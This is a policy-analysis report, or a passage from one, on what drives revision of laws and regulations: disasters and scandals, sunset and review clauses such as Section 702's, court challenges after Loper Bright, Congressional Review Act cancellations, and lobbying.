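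ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, disclosed in February 2005 that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first notified only Californians, because only California required it to. Officials in other states demanded that their residents be notified too, and about 20 states passed notification laws that year, many of them modelled on California's. California had written its law in 2002, after an intruder got into a payroll database of state employees, including legislators. Every state had a notification law by 2018, but Congress never passed a general one.

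Edward Snowden's disclosures created support for reforming American surveillance law, but Congress changed the law only two years later, when an expiry date forced a vote. In June 2013 newspapers used documents he had taken from the National Security Agency to report that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A reform bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate in November 2014. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise the programme. The provision behind it expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection.

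### Accidents that changed little

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days, but Congress passed no law in response. A pending bill that would have given makers of self-driving cars more leeway under the safety standards died in the Senate that year. Blame was also hard to assign, because Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking during automated driving, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

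Equifax, a credit reporting company, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million people. The company had failed to install an available security patch. Congress later cancelled a federal rule that would have helped customers of financial companies sue as a group. In May 2018 it gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, but it didn't set general security standards for companies that hold personal data.

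In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in the state without amending any rule. NHTSA investigated and later fined Cruise for incomplete crash reports, but the federal safety standards stayed the same.

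### What separates the two groups

| Event | National law that followed | Time | Draft before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Radio Act | 4 months | Yes |
| Ginger extract, 1930 | None | | No |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8 months | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Drug amendments | 3 months | Yes |
| Firestone, 2000 | TREAD Act | 3 months | No |
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | None; about 20 state laws that year | | Yes, California's act |
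| Snowden, 2013 | USA Freedom Act | 2 years | No |
| Equifax, 2017 | Free credit freezes only | 8 months | Yes, but disputed |
| Uber, 2018 | None | | A bill to relax limits |
| Cruise, 2023 | None; California suspended permits | | No |

Of the factors suspected of helping accidents and scandals lead to revision, having a draft already written has the best support, and it comes first on Balleisen's list of what makes change significant. Public attention fades within months, and writing a complicated law usually takes longer. The act passed after the Firestone tire failures is the exception, probably because it covered a narrow subject and left the hard parts to NHTSA.

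But a draft isn't enough if its supporters still disagree about it. Congress had considered data breach bills since 2005, but they repeatedly failed over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. A large enough disaster can sometimes break that kind of deadlock. A similar dispute over state liability laws had held up oil spill legislation for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The evidence is lopsided, though, because historians rarely record the drafts that were ready when an accident happened but were never adopted.

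The evidence that a clear culprit leads to revision is weaker. Massengill and Firestone were easy to blame, and the mixed responsibility in Tempe may have protected Uber. But Equifax was also a very clear culprit, and federal prosecutors had convicted the men behind the poisoned ginger extract. Having one company to blame can even reduce the pressure to revise the rules, since officials can punish the company and leave the law alone, as happened with Cruise.

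An agency that already has authority can act quickly after an accident, but a gap in its authority can also be a reason to revise the law. California could stop Cruise quickly without a new law because the state already issued Cruise's permits. In 1937 the FDA's lack of authority was the best argument for giving it more, and its staff had spent years preparing the case. Agencies seem to help a revision along when they have expertise and a list of powers they want.

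Organised victims helped in some cases, but the ginger association shows that numbers alone are not enough. After the sulfanilamide deaths, mothers wrote to Roosevelt and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the advocacy group ACSH. Few people blamed these victims, because they had taken a medicine, often on a doctor's advice, and a third of them were children. The parents who campaigned for rear cameras drew as much sympathy, but they waited six years for an act and another six for the rule.

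An industry's change of position sometimes matters more than the victims of a scandal. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants in 1906, the largest packers dropped their opposition to federal inspection because they needed to win back customers. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act that June. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* adds that the largest packers got taxpayers to cover the cost of inspection, while the new requirements burdened their smaller competitors more.

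## Do sunset and review clauses force revision?

A sunset clause ends a rule on a date legislators know years ahead, whereas accidents are unpredictable. These clauses reliably lead to a vote or a lapse, but only sometimes to a rewritten rule. Review clauses lead to rewriting even less often, and many agencies skip the required evaluations.

### What happens if nobody acts

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does not act. A temporary law ends, while a permanent one continues. Because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, this difference can decide who gets their way.

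Suppose a legislature has 100 members: 45 like a law as it stands, 15 want to keep it with an added safeguard, and 40 want to abolish it. The leaders come from the 45 and decide which bills get a vote. If the law is permanent, they can refuse to schedule a vote on the safeguard. If the law is about to expire, they need 51 votes to keep it, so they have to win over at least six of the 15. If the law has only a review clause, the leaders receive a report that may recommend the safeguard, but they can ignore it.

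Even the sunset clause doesn't guarantee the safeguard, because the side that minds a lapse less has the advantage. If the 15 fear a lapse more than they want the change, the leaders can offer a plain renewal on the last day, leaving the 15 to accept it or risk a lapse.

Gersen recounts that Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, wanted an expiry date on a tax law because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators vote on the army again in public.

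Legislators also have a reason to like sunset clauses that has little to do with review. The effort of passing a temporary law and renewing it once is roughly

*E*₁ + *δ*ᵏ*E*₂

where *E*₁ is the effort of passing it, *E*₂ the effort of renewing it *k* years later, and *δ* the weight legislators give to next year's effort compared with this year's. Say a permanent law would take 100 units of effort, while a five-year version takes 60 because its opponents know it will end. If renewal also takes 60 and *δ* is 0.9, the total is 60 + 0.9⁵ × 60, or about 95. A second renewal raises it to about 116. Gersen adds the effort of defending a permanent law against later changes, and concludes that neither type is always cheaper.

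He also notes that opponents have little reason to try to repeal a law in its second year if it expires after three. A short sunset clause may therefore delay some changes.

Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where legislators are likely to get the first version wrong. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, makes a similar case for new technologies in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She wants legislators to pair each law's end date with a planned evaluation, so that they know more when they vote again.

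Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that legislators use the time before a law expires to learn anything. Her main evidence is American tax law, where fewer than two dozen provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, while a 2010 list by congressional staff had 251. Each expiry date brings the same interest groups back to lobby for renewal, and legislators benefit from their attention and money. She would make laws permanent by default, though she holds this less firmly for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is convincing for tax but she applies it too broadly.

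Kysar points out that Congress can always amend a permanent law that turns out to be mistaken. Her example is the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008, once scientists agreed that such travel posed little health risk. But the mistake stayed in law for 15 years, so the example could just as well support an expiry date.

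### Laws that Congress rewrote on schedule

The US law on drug review fees is the best case for sunset clauses. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, on condition that it spent the money on faster reviews. The authority lasts five years at a time. Before each expiry, the FDA negotiates new fees and review deadlines with the industry, consults patient groups and sends its recommendations to Congress in January of the final year. Congress had renewed the law six times by 2022, and the current version runs to September 2027.

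Congress has also used the renewals to make changes unrelated to fees. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and critics complained that the FDA had too little power over drugs already on the market. Congress responded in the 2007 renewal by giving the agency the power to order new safety studies and label changes. The bill had to pass because the fees were about to expire. Not every renewal adds this much. In 2022 Congress renewed the fees with few additions and passed several of the dropped proposals that December.

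Kysar's worry applies here too. The companies that pay the fees help write the agency's performance goals, and the agency depends on those fees for most of its drug review budget. The law is revised on time partly because the industry wants it revised.

Satellite television followed a similar pattern for three decades. In 1988 Congress let satellite companies relay distant network stations to homes that couldn't receive a local one, without negotiating with every copyright owner. That permission had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014. In 1999 Congress also let the companies carry local stations in the stations' own areas, which made satellite a much stronger competitor to cable. The 2014 renewal also ended an FCC rule on the security cards in cable companies' set-top boxes.

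In December 2019 Congress made the permission permanent but restricted it to a few groups, such as lorry drivers and people in recreational vehicles. By then, technology had made local stations available to most satellite customers, so only a few still needed distant ones. The repeated deadlines gave Congress a chance to review whether the permission was still needed.

### Renewal without revision

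The UK's Motor Car Act 1903 had a sunset clause but barely changed. The act raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and was due to expire at the end of 1906. That year, a royal commission recommended that Parliament abolish the limit. Parliament instead renewed the act every year in a bill that extended a batch of unrelated expiring laws. Members had little chance of using that bill to change the speed limit. The act lasted until the Road Traffic Act 1930, long after ordinary cars could easily exceed 20 miles an hour.

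Expiry can also stop a programme without improving it. In 1993 Congress gave the FCC the power to auction rights to use radio frequencies. That power lapsed on 9 March 2023 after several extensions, the last of them for only weeks or months. Legislators disagreed about frequencies that the Defense Department uses and about how to spend the proceeds. Existing licences stayed valid, so phone service continued.

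Congress restored the auction power almost 28 months later, in the tax and spending act of July 2025, and told the FCC to auction at least 800 megahertz. The expected proceeds, more than $80 billion, helped to offset the cost of the act. The need for that money, rather than the lapse of the power, seems to have prompted Congress to act.

### Section 702

Expiry dates for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act have led to renewal without changes, substantial revision and a lapse. The section lets American intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. The programme also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with the targets, and the main dispute is whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)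 should need a warrant to search for those messages.

Section 702 grew out of a law that Congress passed in August 2007 to last 180 days. Congress let that law expire in February 2008 and enacted Section 702 that July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal since has included a new expiry date, and Congress has generally changed the section through renewals.

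Congress made no important changes when it renewed Section 702 in 2012. In January 2018 it required written procedures for searching the data. It then used a defence bill to move the next deadline from the end of 2023 to April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). The House then rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The law that passed expanded the range of companies that must help with the surveillance, banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and tightened supervision of the FBI.

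FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law doesn't explain the whole decline, because it partly codified approval procedures that the FBI already used. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve its practices, a kind of revision that comparing legal texts would not detect.

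The next deadline was 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, but members of both parties objected, and Congress passed a ten-day extension, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Congress then extended the authority to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favour (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Talks collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead the national intelligence office. Section 702 expired on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, as Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reported.

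Collection under Section 702 continued after the deadline passed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the missed deadline. After that they would need a separate court order for each target, which would be a severe constraint because they had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

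That delay has led to an argument over which Congress should vote on renewing the lapsed section. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore it before the new Congress sits in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, said he had never felt so close to real reform. Campaigners expect more leverage in the new Congress and oppose adding a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). In mid-November legislators had not decided whether to add one.

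The law's supporters now have to pass a bill to restore it, as Gersen's account predicts. But the defence bill would let them restore it without a separate vote on a warrant, much as the batch renewals in Britain kept the speed limit from a vote.

### Reviews that agencies skip

Review clauses put less pressure on agencies to revise rules than sunset clauses do. Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, each regulation with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. They must consider whether the regulation is still needed and how much technology has changed.

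*A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* (Broughel, 2021) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found only three regulations in a decade that had resulted from its reviews of existing rules. Together, the three amended about 130 of the roughly 18,000 sections of regulation that HHS oversees. The changes were large, and two were expected to raise costs, so reviewing an old rule doesn't always loosen it.

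The department did somewhat better when a president ordered reviews. HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* cites a study of reviews under President Obama's 2011 order. The department planned 83 reviews in 2012 and had completed 33 (40%) by the end of August 2013. It still had 40 planned in July 2016 and had completed 19 of them by the following April. A review of the department's practice in 2019 found that staff treated this kind of work as a "rainy day" activity.

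Since 1996, small businesses have been able to sue an agency that ignores Section 610. Few have a strong reason to do so, because winning gets them a review, after which the agency may keep the rule as it is.

Since 2015, British ministers have similarly had to put a five-yearly review clause in most new regulations on business or explain why they have not. In 2022 a House of Lords committee complained that departments often failed to produce the reviews. The European Parliament's research service keeps a checklist of the review clauses in EU laws so that committees know which reports the Commission is due to send them. The checklist helps with overdue reports, but the Commission's reviews of the GDPR and the net neutrality rules were delivered and led to no changes.

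Sometimes a review happens only because a court orders it. The FCC must review its limits on media ownership every four years. It folded its unfinished 2010 review into the 2014 one, which it completed in August 2016. It finished the 2018 review in December 2023, after broadcasters sued and a court set a deadline.

Japan's privacy law shows that a review clause can lead to revision without the threat of expiry. Amendments that took effect in May 2017 required the government to review the law every three years. The privacy regulator ran the first review, and in June 2020 parliament passed a substantial amendment that required companies to report serious data breaches and raised fines. The second review, which began in 2023, went more slowly, and the government had no bill ready for the 2025 session of parliament. The first review probably succeeded largely because a regulator was responsible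 for preparing the changes.

### The rule that would have made other rules expire

In its last weeks, the first Trump administration tried to turn a review duty into a sunset clause. On 4 November 2020, HHS proposed that most of its regulations should expire unless the department reviewed them, and it published the final rule on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office. The figure of 85% unedited regulations comes from this proposal.

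Under the final rule, a regulation would expire ten years after the department issued or last reviewed it, and older regulations had until the end of 2026. Officials would first assess whether each regulation significantly affected small businesses, and only those that did would need a full review. The health secretary could postpone an expiry once, for up to a year.

Even the short assessments would have taken a lot of work. Broughel reports that about 95% of the 18,000 sections would have come due by the end of 2026. If a typical regulation covers five sections, as the department assumed, that is about 3,400 regulations, or around 600 a year. The department had attributed only three changes to such reviews in a decade.

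Broughel, whose research the department had used, estimated that the rule would bring benefits of $5.1 billion to $27.5 billion. The lower figure scales up the savings from the three regulations that had followed earlier reviews. Two of them had raised costs, so the result depends on the third, from 2019. Without it, the same method would have predicted a large loss.

He also assumed that no regulation would expire by accident, because this seldom happened in states with similar laws, including Idaho. But in 2019 Idaho's legislature had adjourned without renewing any of the state's code of regulations. The governor kept most of it in force with temporary rules and used the opportunity to drop many chapters. This supports the argument that expiry can force revision, but weakens the claim that the process is orderly.

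Almost all of the more than 500 comments on the federal proposal opposed it, including those from medical groups, state officials and industry associations. Santa Clara County in California and several other plaintiffs sued on 9 March 2021, 13 days before the rule was due to take effect. The new administration postponed the rule for a year, then for six more months, and withdrew it in May 2022.

In *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022), HHS explained that it now thought it unlawful to schedule thousands of regulations for expiry without considering the importance of each one or the people who relied on it. It also estimated that withdrawal would save about $70 million a year, whereas the original estimate of the rule's cost was $8 million to $25 million. An outside economist had drafted the original estimate, and HHS knew of no department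 economist who had worked on it. HHS acknowledged in the notice that a change of administration was part of the reason for the reversal.

GAO's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2023) found that the withdrawal took effect on 26 July 2022, before the end of the required waiting period after Congress received it.

In 1978 President Carter's administration considered putting expiry dates in regulations but rejected the idea, reasoning that agencies can't eliminate a regulation unless the statute behind it allows that. The states were more enthusiastic about sunset laws. Colorado passed one of the first broad ones in 1976, and by Gersen's count, half the states eventually passed some version. Reviews took a lot of staff time and seemed to achieve little. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded and several states had repealed their laws, according to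 the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*.

The second Trump administration returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order requiring agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, to add expiry dates to their energy regulations. Existing regulations would end about a year later unless the agency extended them, for up to five years at a time. The order did not cover permit systems authorised by statute.

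That October the energy commission issued a direct final rule adding expiry dates to a few dozen regulations it already considered outdated. Agencies that choose which rules will expire are likely to pick the ones nobody would miss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly wrote in 1982 that the state laws had abolished only trivial regulations.

### Money, reviewers and deadlines

| Law or duty | If the deadline passes | What happened |
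|---|---|---|
| Drug review fees (US) | FDA loses the money for reviewers | New terms every five years |
| Satellite television (US) | Relaying distant stations becomes illegal | Five renewals, most with changes; permanent in 2019 |
| Motor Car Act (UK) | The act ends | Renewed yearly in a batch until 1930 |
| Spectrum auctions (US) | New auctions stop | Lapsed for almost 28 months |
| Section 702 (US) | Surveillance stops, but only when court orders expire | Two revisions, then a lapse in 2026 |
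| Section 610 reviews (US) | Nothing, unless somebody sues | Three changed regulations in a decade at HHS |
| Media ownership reviews (US) | Nothing, unless somebody sues | One finished under a court deadline |
| Privacy law review (Japan) | Nothing | Revision in 2020, then delay |

A deadline with a real consequence helps force revision, but renewing the law unchanged also has to be difficult. Parliament could keep the Motor Car Act from expiring with one line in an annual bill. The drug fee law is hard to renew unchanged, almost by accident, because its fees and review targets cover only five years and somebody has to agree on new ones.

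The loss of money puts the most pressure on legislators when it would soon hurt people who can get a bill passed. Without fees, the FDA would have to start laying off reviewers, and drug companies would wait longer for approvals. By contrast, when the auction power lapsed, the government could still collect the missed income later.

Making someone responsible for preparing the revision may matter as much as the deadline. The FDA has to send Congress a proposal, and Japan's regulator prepared revisions without any threat of expiry. Having a draft ready also mattered after accidents. Naming a reviewer isn't enough when the review doesn't have to lead to a revision, as the FCC's late reports show.

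These cases are a poor sample of all sunset clauses because they are the ones people argued about. The 251 expiring tax provisions on the 2010 list each drew far less attention, and a study that followed every expiring law would probably find that plain renewal is more common than in the table.

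## How much do lawsuits, elections and lobbying drive revision?

Courts cancel only a small share of American regulations. Elections mostly change rules that are recent or sharply partisan, and most lobbying for policy change fails for years. Of the 41 entries in the tables for the four fields, five had their first substantive change made by a court, three were first changed because of pressure from businesses or campaigners, and one because of a change of president. These counts understate the influence of all three, because lawsuits, elections and lobbying can also stop a revision or discourage an agency from attempting one.

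### How often courts set rules aside

A company, campaign group or state that a regulation harms can usually challenge it in federal court. Judges mainly check whether the statute gives the agency the power it used and whether the agency reasoned properly. Under the check on reasoning, called "hard look" review, the agency has to show that it weighed the evidence, considered alternatives and answered the main objections, as the Supreme Court required over airbags in *State Farm*. An agency that loses on its reasoning can try again with a better explanation, but one that loses on power usually needs a new statute. Courts sometimes send a faulty rule back but leave it in force while the agency repairs it.

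Many studies of these cases start from court opinions, which leaves out rules that nobody challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, starts from all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration. A major rule is generally one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Opponents challenged 397 of these rules. Courts had ruled on 320 of those and fully upheld 49%. Judges therefore found fault with about 163 rules, or fewer than 9% of all major rules, and some of those lost only one provision.

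Lawsuits against major federal rules have become more common and more successful. Opponents challenged about 17% of the Clinton administration's major rules and 28% of the first Trump administration's. When courts ruled on these challenges, they fully upheld 63% of the Clinton rules but only 31% of the Trump rules. If courts had ruled on every challenge and upheld rules at the same rates, they would have found fault with about 6% of Clinton's major rules and 19% of Trump's. Opponents challenged 76% of the Environmental Protection Agency's major rules but 18% of the health department's. The FCC won almost three-quarters of its cases outright, so its defeats over net neutrality were unusual.

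### What Loper Bright changed

Many American statutes are decades older than the products they now cover, so agencies often update a rule by reading old words in a new way. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of ambiguous words even if they preferred another (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, a dispute over whether a 1976 fisheries law let officials make fishing companies pay for observers on their boats. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, so an agency that wants to change its reading has to persuade them that the new one is best.

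Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that federal appeals courts upheld 71% of the 1,558 agency interpretations they reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57%, and their chances depended heavily on how the court read the statute:

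| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* still applied | 5 | 5 |
| The statute's meaning was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 |

An agency is therefore in a much better position to update a rule if Congress told it to do what is "appropriate" than if Congress wrote a fixed definition, as it did for internet services. A "win" here means only that the court accepted the agency's reading, and courts struck down a few of those rules for other reasons. The drop from 71% to 57% is also a rough comparison, because the two studies cover different mixes of cases. Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports regulation. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation,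 a group on the other side, cites the same drop as evidence that judges are doing their job.

The Supreme Court said that earlier rulings upholding particular rules under *Chevron* still stand. This may encourage agencies to leave an old rule alone, because its replacement would have to pass the stricter test. But old rules that no court has reviewed became more vulnerable a few days after *Loper Bright*, when the Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees in *Corner Post*. The six-year limit on such lawsuits now starts when a rule first harms the company suing, so a new business can challenge a rule of any age.

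### Does the fear of lawsuits stop agencies from revising?

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become rigid, or "ossified". From the early 1970s judges demanded fuller explanations, while Congress and the White House required more analyses. Agencies responded by building enormous records to protect each rule in court. McGarity thought that, as a result, agencies failed to regulate, took longer to issue rules, abandoned proposals and turned to informal guidance. Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, reasoned that an agency will seldom write a rule if doing so takes five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and the rule then has only a 50% chance in court. These obstacles should hinder revision equally, since amending a rule generally takes the same steps as issuing it.

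Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions at the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They collected every rule the department put through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years up to 1975 with the later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified.

Most of the predictions failed. The department issued over 50% more proposals and final rules a year in the later period, and it finalised 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. It did not issue more rules without public comment. But it became slower, finishing about 80% of the earlier proposals within 200 days and only about 40% of the later ones. The time it needed to finish 90% of proposals rose from one year to two. Some of the extra time probably went into explaining the rules, because the average final rule from the National Park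 Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. Fewer than 1% of the department's rules took five years or more.

A review on the legal website Jotwell cites other studies that also cast doubt on ossification. One examined 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies and found that the rulings did not significantly impede the agencies' policy goals. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to the Yackees' choice of data and period. A more basic limitation, which the Yackees acknowledge, is that they could not count rules the department decided not to propose. They also measured time only from the proposal, so their method would have missed all 15 years of NHTSA's work on the 1989 car seat petitions.

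In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues followed 183 rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, the FCC and the workplace safety agency, and found 462 revisions since the 1970s. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, but two-thirds of the revisions went through procedures designed for small corrections and uncontroversial changes. The other revisions, about 154, went through notice and comment, less than one per rule over several decades.

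These studies suggest that procedure slows agencies but does not stop ordinary updates. The delays are worst for a small number of costly or disputed rules, including some of the best-known technology rules.

### Cancelling rules after an election

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a regulation faster than a new president's agencies can repeal it. Agencies must send each final rule to Congress, and members then have 60 days, not counting recesses, to introduce a resolution against it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024). Each resolution cancels one whole rule. It needs a simple majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and senators can't filibuster it.

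Under the Congressional Review Act, if an agency issues a rule too late in one Congress, the next Congress gets a new period to cancel it. According to American Action Forum's *CRA Tracker*, the act typically works only when a new president from another party takes office and that party controls both chambers. Otherwise the president can veto the resolution to cancel the rule, as Joe Biden did 11 times in 2023 and 2024.

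Broadband privacy rules were an early target in 2017. The FCC had written them because its 2015 decision to treat internet providers as common carriers put the providers outside the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It adopted the rules by a 3–2 vote on 27 October 2016, 12 days before the presidential election. They would have required providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as their location and browsing history. The providers objected that Google and Facebook, which the FTC supervised, could use similar data under looser rules.

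Republicans won the presidency and kept control of Congress. On 23 March 2017 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the rules, and the House did the same five days later, 215 to 205. President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April, 158 days after the FCC had adopted the rules and before the consent requirement took effect.

The act's ban on reissuing a similar rule makes such a cancellation harder to undo than an ordinary repeal. The FCC later brought back one part of the cancelled rules, the duty to report data breaches, which led to the Sixth Circuit case described earlier. It has not brought back the consent requirement.

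Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a rule only once in the act's first 20 years, in 2001, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. It cancelled 15 rules in 2017, one in 2018 and three in 2021. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 22 cancellations that Trump had signed in his second term by 11 December 2025, more than in all earlier years combined. That is still few compared with the roughly 3,000 final rules agencies publish each year.

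Some of the 2025 cancellations stretched the scope of the act. Three of them concerned federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission limits than the national ones. Congress's auditors had concluded that such waivers were not rules, but the Senate decided on 21 May 2025 that they were and voted to cancel them the next day, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

Agencies reverse their own legal positions less often than the net neutrality dispute suggests. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which a federal appeals court upheld an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The agencies could later have switched to a different reasonable reading, but they adopted a contradictory one in only three cases, each after the White House had changed parties. Those cases concerned net neutrality,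 financial reports by certain union bodies and student aid for vocational courses.

Bressman and Stack counted a reversal only when officials changed their reading of the law. Federal officials removed protection from the gray wolf and later restored it without changing their reading, so the study did not count this as a reversal. It therefore understates how many rules change after an election.

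Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 policy issues in Washington before and after the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush won the presidency that Bill Clinton was leaving. The change of president substantially affected just over 15% of the issues that carried over from one Congress to the next. In seven cases, a change that Clinton or his party had blocked went ahead. In three others, Bush reversed something Clinton had done, including the workplace injury rule that Congress cancelled in 2001. The election affected 43% of the strongly partisan issues and hardly any of the nonpartisan ones.

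### Lobbying for a change

Most research on lobbying starts from famous successes. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this by selecting organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation about the most recent issue they had dealt with, so the issues ranged from trade with China to the pay of clinical social workers.

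After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. For issues where policy had not yet changed, the chance of change was about 17% a year in the first two years and 8% a year in the next two. The average rule probably changes less often, because every issue in the sample had at least one organisation working on it.

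Advocates' resources accounted for less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to a summary from Chicago Reference. Wealthy groups tended to attract wealthy opponents, and existing policy already reflected what powerful groups had won before. Whether the president's administration defended the current policy mattered more. If it did, the estimated chance of a change within two years fell from 24% to 6%.

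The US video rental privacy law shows how a company can start a revision. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of videos rented by the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of November 1988, which barred video shops from disclosing customers' rentals without written consent each time.

The law stayed unchanged as streaming replaced video shops. In 2011 Netflix let customers in several countries automatically share what they watched on Facebook, but not in the United States, because of the 1988 act. It pressed Congress to let customers consent once, online, to sharing all their future viewing. The House passed a bill that December, 303 to 116. In the Senate, supporters of email privacy added a requirement that police get a warrant for stored messages. Congress passed the video change without that requirement, and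 President Obama signed it in January 2013, just over 24 years after the original act. Customers could now consent online for up to two years at a time. The 180-day rule for email, which had no single company so eager to change it, stayed in the statute.

### Shaping and blocking a change

Lobbyists can also shape a revision that somebody else has started. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions and found that only 32% of the proposed duties survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 changed, while agencies added about 6,700 new ones. Some of the missing duties had probably been reworded. Leahey's data also can't show whether a duty disappeared because of a public comment, a White House objection or the agency's own change of mind.

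*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies appeared to alter their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. The study probably missed some business influence. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found that before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules on toxic air pollutants, industry contacted it far more often than public interest groups did. Anything a company won at that stage would already be in the proposal, so comparing the proposal with the final rule would not reveal it.

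Lobbying that blocks a revision is even harder to detect, because the old text remains just as it would if nobody had tried to change it. Lobbying that starts a revision leaves a new text, a date and usually a company that asked for it. Defenders of existing rules often don't need to do anything. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, 26% of the sides seeking change met no active opposition, and a third said that a lack of attention or support had hurt their chances. Defenders may also keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to a challenger.

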